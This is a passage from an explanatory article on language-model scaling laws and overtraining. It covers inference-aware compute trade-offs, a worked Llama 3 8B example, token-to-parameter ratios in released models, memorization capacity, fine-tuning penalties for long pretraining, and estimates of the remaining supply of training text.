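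When inference demand is small compared with the training data, the optimal model size and amount of training data barely change. For a model that matches the quality of a compute-optimal 7B model (7 billion parameters) and will serve 100 billion tokens, the recommended design has 6 billion parameters and uses 1.18 times the data. The change is much larger for a model of 30B quality that will serve 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6B model on 2.84 times the data then minimizes total compute, reducing it by 28%.

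These figures use the original 2022 constants, which pair the 30B model with 1.56 trillion tokens, or 52 per parameter. The refitted law of Besiroglu and colleagues pairs it with 0.58 trillion. Repeating the calculation with the refit gives an 11.6B model trained on about 4.2 times the data, and the saving rises to 43%, so the corrected constants strengthen the case for overtraining.

The derivation makes assumptions that a developer might question: that loss is the only measure of quality, that demand is known before training starts, and that two models with equal loss will be used equally. Sardana and colleagues note that the smaller model may be more popular because it answers faster. The derivation also applies the scaling law at ratios of tokens to parameters far above those of most of the runs used to fit it. Training experiments by Sardana and colleagues suggest that the law overestimates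 the benefit of very long training, which the next section discusses.

### A worked example

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. On the refitted law, a model with that size and training has a parameter term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.032, which puts its predicted loss 0.205 nats above the fitted floor. (This illustrates the trade-off and does not estimate Llama's actual loss.)

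A compute-optimal model with the same loss has to divide the 0.205 almost evenly, into a parameter term of 0.105 and a data term of 0.100. Solving each term for its variable gives

$$N = \left(\frac{482.01}{0.1050}\right)^{1/0.3478} \approx 33.8 \text{ billion}, \qquad D = \left(\frac{2085.43}{0.0998}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 0.645 \text{ trillion}$$

Training this larger model takes 1.31 × 10^23 operations, and training the 8B model takes 7.2 × 10^23, about 5.5 times as many. But the 8B model saves 2 × (33.8 − 8) billion operations, or about 5.15 × 10^10, on each token it serves. Dividing the extra training compute by this saving shows that the 8B model uses less compute overall after serving 11.4 trillion tokens.

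However, breaking even is a low standard because it compares the 8B model only with the 34B one, even though all five models in the table have the same predicted loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Data term | Training compute (10^23) | Total compute with 11.4T tokens served (10^23) | Served tokens at which this size is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
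| 33.8B | 0.645T | 19 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 20B | 1.23T | 61 | 0.126 | 0.079 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.9T |
| 13B | 2.78T | 214 | 0.146 | 0.059 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 11.5T |
| 10B | 5.87T | 587 | 0.160 | 0.045 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 43T |
| 8B | 15T | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 190T |

At the break-even point, the 34B and 8B models use the same amount of compute, and a 13B model would do the same work with 43% less. The 8B model uses the least compute of the three only after serving about 190 trillion tokens.

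The first reductions below the compute-optimal size add little training compute. Going from 34 to 20 billion parameters adds 13% to the training compute and cuts the compute per served token by 41%, so the savings offset the extra training after 0.6 trillion served tokens. The last step, from 10 to 8 billion, doubles the training compute but saves only a fifth of the compute per served token, so offsetting it takes 92 trillion tokens. Moderate overtraining is therefore a good choice for almost any model that people will use. On this accounting, ratios near 2,000 tokens per parameter need very high demand or some other justification.

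The law also sets a minimum model size for reaching this loss. Below about 4.9 billion parameters, or 15% of the compute-optimal size, the parameter term alone exceeds 0.205, and no amount of data can make up the difference. (Sardana and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion of about 30%.) The limit affects developers in practice even when they stay well above it, because a 6B model would need 158 trillion tokens.

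### What a served token costs in money

Counting operations understates the cost of serving a model. During training, a processor handles many tokens at once and typically achieves 40 to 60% of its peak speed. When a model generates an answer, it produces tokens one at a time, and the processor is idle most of the time while the weights load from memory. Sardana and colleagues cite utilization as low as 1%. Prompt tokens cost less than generated tokens because the model can read them in parallel.

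They therefore repeated the analysis in dollars. They assumed 50% utilization for training and for reading prompts and 1% for generation, with an average request of 70 prompt tokens and 215 generated ones. They also assumed that the developer serves the model at lower numerical precision on cheaper hardware, which recovers part of the cost. For a model of 30B quality that serves about 5 trillion tokens, the two ways of counting give very different advice:

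| What the developer minimizes | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 16.4B | 3.27T | 199 | 16% |
| Dollars | 8.58B | 12.1T | 1,410 | 58% |

The second recommendation is close to what Meta did with Llama 3 8B. On these assumptions, a serving operation costs on average more than ten times as much as a training operation, which has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying demand by that factor. With a factor of ten, the break-even point in the worked example falls from 11.4 to 1.1 trillion served tokens, and the demand at which the 8B model is cheapest falls from 190 to 19 trillion. Sardana and colleagues put the demand for popular models at billions of tokens a day. At ten billion a day, a model would serve 1.1 trillion tokens in under four months and 11.4 trillion in just over three years.

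The factor depends heavily on how the model is used. Chat requests like those in the example are mostly output, but AI agents, which do long tasks by calling tools and reading the results, mostly process input. With nine prompt tokens for every generated token, the factor is only about two at the same prices.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model built for this kind of work. The model uses 8 billion parameters on each prompt token and 16 billion on each token it generates. Much of the report concerns the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read. The cache takes up more memory and bandwidth as a task gets longer, and the amount depends on the architecture as well as the parameter count. The formula of 2N per token omits the cache, so at long contexts a smaller N is only one of several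 ways to make a model cheaper to run.

### When the size comes first

The lifetime-cost argument assumes a fixed target loss and lets the model's size vary. But for many small models, developers choose the size first, because the model has to fit in the memory of a phone or a single graphics card. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, has about 1.1 billion parameters and was intended for devices with little memory and compute. Before the later stages of training, its developers trained it on 5.03 trillion tokens, or about 4,700 per parameter.

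Once the model's size N is fixed, more or better data is the main way to improve it, and the developer can keep adding tokens until the improvement no longer justifies the cost. There is no break-even point with a larger model, because a larger model was never an option. When developers release the weights for anyone to download, other people pay for much of the serving, so the developer's own running costs can't fully explain the ratio of tokens to parameters either, though a model that is cheap to run is still more attractive to users.

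A developer training models of several sizes may also use the same text for all of them. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each. The largest was close to Meta's own estimate of the compute optimum, and the smallest had almost 50 times as many tokens per parameter. The developer pays to collect and clean the text only once, a cost that Sardana and colleagues' formula leaves out.

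### Drawing many answers from a small model

A single answer per question is not the only way to use a model. On a mathematics or programming problem, a developer can draw many answers and keep one that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A small model can make more attempts at a problem than a large one with the same compute, which gives developers another reason to prefer small models. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 75% chance of at least one success in 27 independent attempts.

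Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built this into the choice of N and D. Their "Train-to-Test" laws have two separate budgets, 6ND for training and 2Nk for answering a question, so the number of attempts is k = C_inf/(2N), where C_inf is the answering budget. In one version, they add a term for the attempts to the usual law:

$$L(N, D, k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

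The loss here is the average of −log pass@k on a set of tasks instead of the loss on ordinary text. With both budgets fixed, a larger model loses tokens and attempts at the same time. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{\gamma G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

The right-hand side has an extra positive term, so the best model has a larger parameter term than the compute-optimal one and is therefore smaller. The other version predicts accuracy directly. It lets question difficulty vary, because putting the average success rate into the pass@k formula would overestimate the result (extra attempts help little on questions the model almost never gets right). The best model is heavily overtrained in both versions, and more so in the accuracy version.

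Roberts and colleagues fitted the laws to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They took 85 from Porian and colleagues' experiments and trained 21 overtrained ones themselves. The eight tasks included predicting the last word of a passage, school science questions and simple synthetic puzzles. They compared the best overtrained model with the best model from ordinary compute-optimal scaling, each with 2.56 × 10^19 operations for training and 2 × 10^9 for answering. The overtrained model scored higher on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, the last-word task, a 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter reached 49.9% with 27 attempts, while a 455-million-parameter model trained on about 21 tokens per parameter reached 27.3% with two attempts.

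LAMBADA is the cleanest of these comparisons. On five of the other tasks, the ordinary model was the largest in the collection, with 901 million parameters. By C = 6ND, this budget allows only about five tokens per parameter for a model of that size, so it was probably undertrained, which makes the advantage of overtraining look larger. Some of the scores were also close to zero. On ARC-Easy, a science test, the overtrained model scored 0.14% and the ordinary model 0.07%. The advantage still held after fine-tuning (further training on the tasks themselves) on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tried it, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat.

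The set-up favours small models in two further ways. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, but a user who can't check the answers still has to pick one. The formula also counts only 2N operations per attempt, which is the compute for a single token, so it ignores the length of the prompt and the answer. The results support overtraining for tasks where answers are easy to check reliably, such as code with good tests, but they come from models far smaller than those people use for such work. Roberts and colleagues extrapolate to 10^25 operations, nearly 400,000 times their largest training budget, and leave testing at larger scales to future work.

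### Would a profit-maximizing firm overtrain?

Minimizing cost at a given quality leaves open how good the model should be. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, let the firm choose that too. The firm in their theory sells t tokens at a price that rises with the model's quality q and falls with the number sold:

$$\text{price} = \omega f(q) - \delta t, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{6ND + 2Nt}{H}$$

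H is the number of operations a dollar buys, and ω and δ are constants. The function f comes from the assumption that each customer buys only if quality is above some minimum. Hao and Merrill also assume that the firm has no competitors, that its data is free, and that improvements in quality never bring in customers at an increasing rate.

Their remaining assumption settles the question of overtraining in advance. They take quality to be

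$$q = \min\{aN^{\alpha},\, bD^{\beta}\}$$

which makes parameters and data work like left and right shoes. Once either runs short, more of the other adds nothing. A firm that wants to maximize profit must then have aN^α = bD^β, since anything beyond that costs money without improving the model. With equal exponents, the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant, and serving demand can't change it. The theory therefore can't explain why developers overtrain. Hao and Merrill defend the formula as an approximation to the 2022 law, but that law does let data replace parameters. They calculate its elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other, as about 0.76. Fixed proportions would make it zero.

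With the usual scaling law in place of the minimum, firms again overtrain. Whatever quality and sales a firm chooses, it maximizes profit by producing them at the lowest cost, and the cheapest combination of N and D is the solution to Sardana and colleagues' problem. Market power and the shape of demand affect the ratio of D to N only by changing the quality and sales the firm chooses.

The theory is more informative about the total amount of training. If demand grows with the logarithm of quality, the best model size N and amount of data D are each at most proportional to H, so cheaper hardware leads to larger models and more data. But if a firm has run out of data, the amount it has determines its best model size, so cheaper hardware only reduces its training bill.

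Hao and Merrill estimate that, with logarithmic demand, profit-optimal spending on training can grow by at most a factor of 4.1 a year. They conclude that developers are expanding too fast, because training compute is growing fivefold a year. But this compares a limit on dollars with growth in operations. If hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, as they estimate, a fivefold rise in operations raises spending only about 3.65-fold, which is within the limit.

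### Ratios in released models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish a model's size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has collected these figures for models from Chinchilla to Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table combines some of these figures with those for GPT-3, Llama 3 8B and some newer models. The figures for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, two small models with openly documented training, come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) and include the later, specialized stages of pretraining. The 2026 rows come from *K2-Horizon*, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous DeepSeek generation.

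A mixture-of-experts model has two ratios of training tokens to parameters, one counting all its parameters and the other counting only the small part it uses on each token. The two ratios are equal in a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

| Model | Year | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
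| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175B | 0.3T | 1.7 | same |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | same |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7B | 2T | 286 | same |
| Qwen-72B | 2023 | 72B | 3T | 42 | same |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8B | 15T | 1,875 | same |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70B | 15T | 214 | same |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 39 | same |
| Qwen2-72B | 2024 | 73B | 7T | 96 | same |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 73B | 18T | 248 | same |
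| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671B (37B) | 14.8T | 22 | 400 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3B | 11.2T | 3,700 | same |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7B | 6.1T | 870 | same |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000B (32B) | 15.5T | 15.5 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284B (13B) | 32T | 113 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600B (49B) | 33T | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 748B (16B) | 45T | 60 | 2,810 |
| K2-Horizon, smallest | 2026 | 1.1B | 5.0T | 4,700 | same |

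(The total for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash includes 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory, and its training tokens include images. Counting the 8 billion parameters that it uses on prompts, the active ratio is about 5,600.)

Among dense models, Alibaba's Qwen series shows the change most clearly. Over three generations, its training data grew from 3 to 18 trillion tokens while the model size stayed at about 72 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025, and recent models had about 20 times the ratio that the 2022 scaling laws suggest. These ratios are sometimes misreported. Roberts and colleagues put Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 290 is its number of tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the recommended 20.

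DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all mixture-of-experts models, have close to 20 training tokens per total parameter but 400 or more per active parameter, so the two columns suggest opposite conclusions about whether they are overtrained. Operations per token depend on the active count, so this design gives developers another way to reduce the compute needed to run a model without giving up parameters. Z.ai moved in this direction from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5, raising total parameters from 355 to 744 billion but active parameters only from 32 to 40 billion (*GLM-5*, 2026).

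Ratios of tokens to active parameters also need a different baseline from the ratios of dense models. *On AI scaling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the compute-optimal ratio for a model that uses about 3% of its parameters is six times the dense value, or about 220 tokens per active parameter at the training budget of Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also uses about 3%, so by this rough estimate it is overtrained by a factor of three. Compared with a baseline of 20 tokens per parameter, the factor would be more than thirty. Whether the active or the total parameter count better predicts the approximation error is discussed later, with the error terms of released models.

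The developers of the leading closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the parameter and token counts needed for this table, so outsiders do not know their ratios. These companies pay to serve their models to very large numbers of users, which gives them a strong reason to overtrain. But they can also improve small models in other ways. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI judged it likely that two earlier closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were products of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to match the outputs of a larger one. If so, even a published ratio would leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

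## What happens to a model's loss and usefulness when it is heavily overtrained?

The cost argument for overtraining holds only if the scaling law stays accurate at thousands of tokens per parameter. Long training may also change a model in ways that its loss doesn't reflect.

### A floor set by the model's size

When N is fixed and D grows, only the data term of the law changes. It shrinks towards zero, and the predicted loss approaches

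$$E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

Under the scaling law, the loss of a model with N parameters cannot fall below a fixed floor, however many tokens it is trained on. With the refitted constants, the floor for an 8-billion-parameter model is 0.173 nats above the irreducible loss E. Each tenfold increase in tokens removes 57% of the remaining data term.

| Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Parameter term as share of both |
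|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16T | 0.173 | 0.166 | 51% |
| 200 | 1.6T | 0.173 | 0.072 | 71% |
| 2,000 | 16T | 0.173 | 0.031 | 85% |
| 20,000 | 160T | 0.173 | 0.013 | 93% |

The predicted loss keeps falling as training data increases because the data term never reaches zero, but successive tenfold increases in data lower the loss by only 0.095, 0.041 and 0.018 nats. A loss curve that is still falling can therefore have a floor, and experiments have to measure how quickly the gains shrink to locate it.

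### Training at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of six sizes, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Each model made a single pass over web text and code. As the number of tokens per parameter rose, loss kept falling without a plateau, and average accuracy on a large set of tasks kept rising. The same reduction in loss brought a larger gain in accuracy when loss was already low, so the slow improvements in loss late in training may help accuracy more than their size suggests.

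Only the sweep's 150-million-parameter model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, in two runs at 5,000 and 10,000. The models with more than a billion parameters stopped at 250 or 500, except the largest, which had a single run at 20. The sweep therefore reached Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters only with a model about a fiftieth as large.

To see whether ordinary runs predict long ones, Sardana and colleagues fitted the law to successively larger subsets of their data. The last two columns of the table apply each fit to a 150-million-parameter model. (The published constants are rounded, so these two columns are good only to about 0.1 nats.)

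| Runs in the fit (tokens per parameter) | α | β | E | Predicted floor, E + A/N^α | Predicted fall in loss from 20 to 10,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 2.6 | 0.57 |

The fit to runs at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimates the benefit of very long training by nearly half, compared with the fit to all the data. It also puts the loss floor, E, about 0.8 nats lower, which is a large difference for anyone who interprets E as the entropy of text. Runs at ordinary ratios contain little information about the floor because the data term is still large in all of them.

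None of the fits matched the long runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. Sardana and colleagues suspect the formula is too rigid to describe both very small and larger models. The run at 10,000 tokens per parameter also used a batch size six times that of the model's other runs, so part of the mismatch may come from optimization.

### Is there a critical model size?

In 2023, de Vries, in *Go smol or go home*, used the law to ask how far a developer can shrink a model without raising its loss. Take a compute-optimal model with N parameters and D tokens. Shrink it to kN parameters, and let m be the factor by which the data must grow to keep the loss the same:

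$$\frac{A}{(kN)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(mD)^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the optimum the parameter term is β/α times the data term, which gives

$$m = \left[1 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(k^{-\alpha} - 1\right)\right]^{-1/\beta}$$

Training compute grows by a factor of km at any budget. The blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation with the corrected constants, and the table compares its results with those from de Vries's version of the original constants.

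| Size relative to compute-optimal | Compute needed, original constants | Compute needed, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.03 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 40% | 1.42 | 1.59 |
| 30% | about 2 | 2.66 |
| 25% | 2.88 | 4.62 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 15.4 |

De Vries placed a "critical model size" at about 30% of the compute-optimal size, where reaching the same loss takes twice the compute, and described it as a region of diminishing returns, "not a hard threshold". Llama 3 8B is below this size, at 24% of the size of the compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss.

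The law's hard minimum size is smaller. It is the k at which the bracket reaches zero, (1 + α/β)^(−1/α), which is about 10% of the compute-optimal size with de Vries's constants. The corrected constants gave 15% for Llama 3 8B's loss, and Sardana and colleagues' fit to all 47 runs gives about 4%.

A small model's loss can keep falling without ever matching a larger model's, because its floor may lie above the larger model's loss. A critical size could therefore still exist, although Sardana and colleagues saw no plateau in their experiments and say this gives no support to one. A direct test would train models at perhaps 5, 10 and 20% of the compute-optimal size until they either reached the target loss or clearly could not. Until someone does that, the constants determine the limit only to within a factor of about four.

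### Predicting overtrained models from small ones

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested whether cheap experiments can predict the loss of an overtrained model. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Assuming that α = β, they rewrote the law in terms of training compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

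$$L(C, M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right) C^{-\eta}, \qquad \eta = \alpha/2$$

The part with a comes from the parameter term and grows with M, while the part with b comes from the data term and shrinks. The reducible loss falls as the same power of compute at every fixed ratio, so overtraining to a given ratio multiplies it by a constant. If η is about 0.18, as the refitted constants suggest, the reducible loss is 20% above the optimum for the same compute at 32 times the best ratio, and 36% above it at 100 times. Measured losses followed this pattern from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, and Sardana and colleagues found nearly the same slopes at ratios from 20 to 500.

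Gadre and colleagues then fitted the formula to five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters, and predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. That run took 300 times the compute of the five combined, and the prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss. This is consistent with the trouble Sardana and colleagues had, because one of the five runs already used 320 tokens per parameter. The fit had to extrapolate only twofold in the ratio of tokens to parameters, while a fit to ratios up to 100 has to extrapolate a hundredfold to reach 10,000.

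The result supports the claim that overtrained losses are predictable more strongly than the claim that the two terms have the right sizes. At a loss of 2.5 nats, a 0.7% error is about 0.018 nats, which is nearly the reduction the refitted law predicts from doubling this run's tokens. Four of the five runs used 20 tokens per parameter, so only a single 11-million-parameter model makes it possible to separate the terms. Gadre and colleagues also tuned their training settings only at 20 tokens per parameter, which may have left some extra optimization error in the longer runs.

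To get from loss to usefulness, they fitted a curve in which the average error rate on 17 tasks depends only on the loss:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The curve predicted the overtrained model's average error rate to within 3.6%. Error rates on single tasks were much harder to predict. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the prediction for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was wrong by 26 to 82% depending on the training text. In both studies, loss predicted average accuracy well for both short and long training. That supports the cost argument's assumption that models with equal loss are about equally good, at least before fine-tuning.

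### Do small models fill up?

A small model's loss might have a floor because the model runs out of capacity to store what it reads. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity directly by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together carry about 47 bits of information. A model could get these details right only by storing them, because one person's details couldn't be worked out from another's.

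Networks of many sizes and shapes could store about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could thus learn roughly four million biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

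Models use their capacity less efficiently on real training text. When seven eighths of the tokens were "junk" (biographies that appeared too rarely for the model to learn), capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures per fact, but only 1.3-fold at 1,000 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. A model may therefore lack a fact it had the capacity to store because the fact appeared too rarely in the training data or alongside too much junk.

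Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern to learn. They measured how many bits the model saves when used to encode its training strings. As the training set grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision went unused. Gradient descent may miss better solutions, so these figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold.

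Later measurements on other kinds of random data were lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter with random binary sequences. In its experiments, larger models also needed fewer presentations to memorize a sequence, and the largest one-layer model learned some new sequences from a single presentation. Size therefore affects how much a model learns from each token as well as how much it can store, and the additive law leaves out this kind of interaction.

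Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the finding of all these studies that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly, with up to 40,000 passes over the data and careful tuning. The width it needed grew only logarithmically as the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920. But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which grew with the number of facts because each new entity needed its own entry. A weight stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information, so the total number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the information in the random facts. The result is a reason to suspect that earlier studies trained too briefly, but it doesn't remove this limit.

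Small models therefore reach their memorization capacity early in training. A capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter is enough to memorize about one token per parameter, given the 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token reported for ordinary text. Even a compute-optimal model is trained on 20 times that many tokens. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on web text, loss on new text began to improve only once the training set had outgrown the model's capacity. The models then kept less information about each particular passage and more about patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues also predict that, above about 100 tokens per parameter, a model's loss on an average passage cannot be used to tell whether the passage was in its training data. A model can therefore keep improving long after it reaches capacity by replacing what it stores with more useful information.

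Heavily overtrained models are likely to miss facts that appear in only a few documents, because they can't infer those facts from general patterns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Release date had no detectable effect after controlling for size. Developers greatly increased the number of training tokens per parameter over the same years, so the extra training doesn't seem to have helped models recall more obscure facts.

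This is the closest anyone has come to measuring a floor set by model size in released models, but the result has weaknesses. Newer models differ from older ones in the mix of their training text and in their later training, as well as in the amount of text. Li also dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably makes the relation with size look tighter than it is. Accuracy on obscure questions can't be converted into nats per token, so the result can't be used to find the height of the floor in the scaling law.

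### Fine-tuning and rounding

Developers rarely release a pretrained model without changing it further. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model improved throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on instruction following and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, which put it level with a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens as it was.

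The decline set in at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or more than 2,000 per parameter. Recent small models such as SmolLM3, which was trained on 3,700 tokens per parameter, reach that ratio. OLMo-7B showed no decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter, so the larger model may have a higher threshold or may not have reached it.

Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as in training length. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Eventually this damage grew faster than the model improved, so beyond some point more pretraining made the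 noised model worse. That point came earlier with more noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

Their theory explains the effect in a two-layer linear network of width d, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² of error. But noise of variance γ² in the weights adds about 2dγ²σ of error through that feature, so the net change is

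$$\left(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma\right)\sigma$$

Strong features are worth learning despite the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², each new one makes the noisy network worse.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning changes the weights less and can reduce the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of six tasks, long pretraining still hurt performance on two of them. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six.

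Rounding the weights to fewer bits makes a model cheaper to serve, but it also changes every weight slightly. If these changes act like random noise, they should hurt longer-trained models more, and a developer who overtrains to save on serving would lose some of the benefit by rounding. This is a plausible inference, but Springer and colleagues tested added noise rather than rounding. Allen-Zhu and Li did round their models. At eight bits per weight, the models lost no stored knowledge, but at four bits their capacity fell from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. They didn't compare shorter and longer training in that test. Their result suggests that the eight-bit serving in Sardana and colleagues' cost estimates is fairly safe, and that any penalty for overtraining is more likely to appear at four bits.

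In Roberts and colleagues' Train-to-Test experiments, however, overtrained models still did better than compute-optimal ones after fine-tuning. On SciQ, the easiest of the three sets of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 56.1% and the best compute-optimal model scored 29.0%. When the fine-tuning loss was computed only on the answers, the scores were 66.8% and 57.6%. The overtrained models also scored higher on the other two sets, where all scores were below 10%.

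Springer and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and found that extra tokens can do harm, whereas Roberts and colleagues kept the compute fixed and found that a smaller model with more tokens beat a larger one with fewer. In the closer SciQ comparison, the smaller model had 84 million parameters to the larger one's 347 million, so it got about four times as many attempts at each question, and its lead doesn't mean that its single answers were better. Both findings can be true, because a small overtrained model can be the best use of a budget even if it would have fine-tuned slightly better with less pretraining. The somewhat lower ratio that Roberts and colleagues recommend after fine-tuning fits the results of Springer and colleagues. Neither study included reinforcement learning, so the effect of heavy overtraining on that stage is still unknown.

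## What happens when fresh training data runs short?

Heavy overtraining uses a lot of text, and the usual scaling law assumes that every token is new. A developer that runs out of new text can repeat what it has, build a larger model, or generate more with another model. The number of tokens processed and the number of unique tokens then affect the loss differently, so a single token count, D, no longer describes the data.

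### Supply and demand

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public text people have written. They used Google's index to estimate that the searchable web has about 250 billion pages. At some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and roughly four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, this comes to about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, which leaves 50 to 200 trillion unique tokens. They then scaled this up to an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, because developers can use text more than once. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the effective stock.

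Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest training sets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and found that such sets had grown 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Some later papers, including *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026), cite this as a forecast for 2026, which is only the early end of the range. At the same growth rate, the largest training sets would reach about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 45 trillion, is a little below that.

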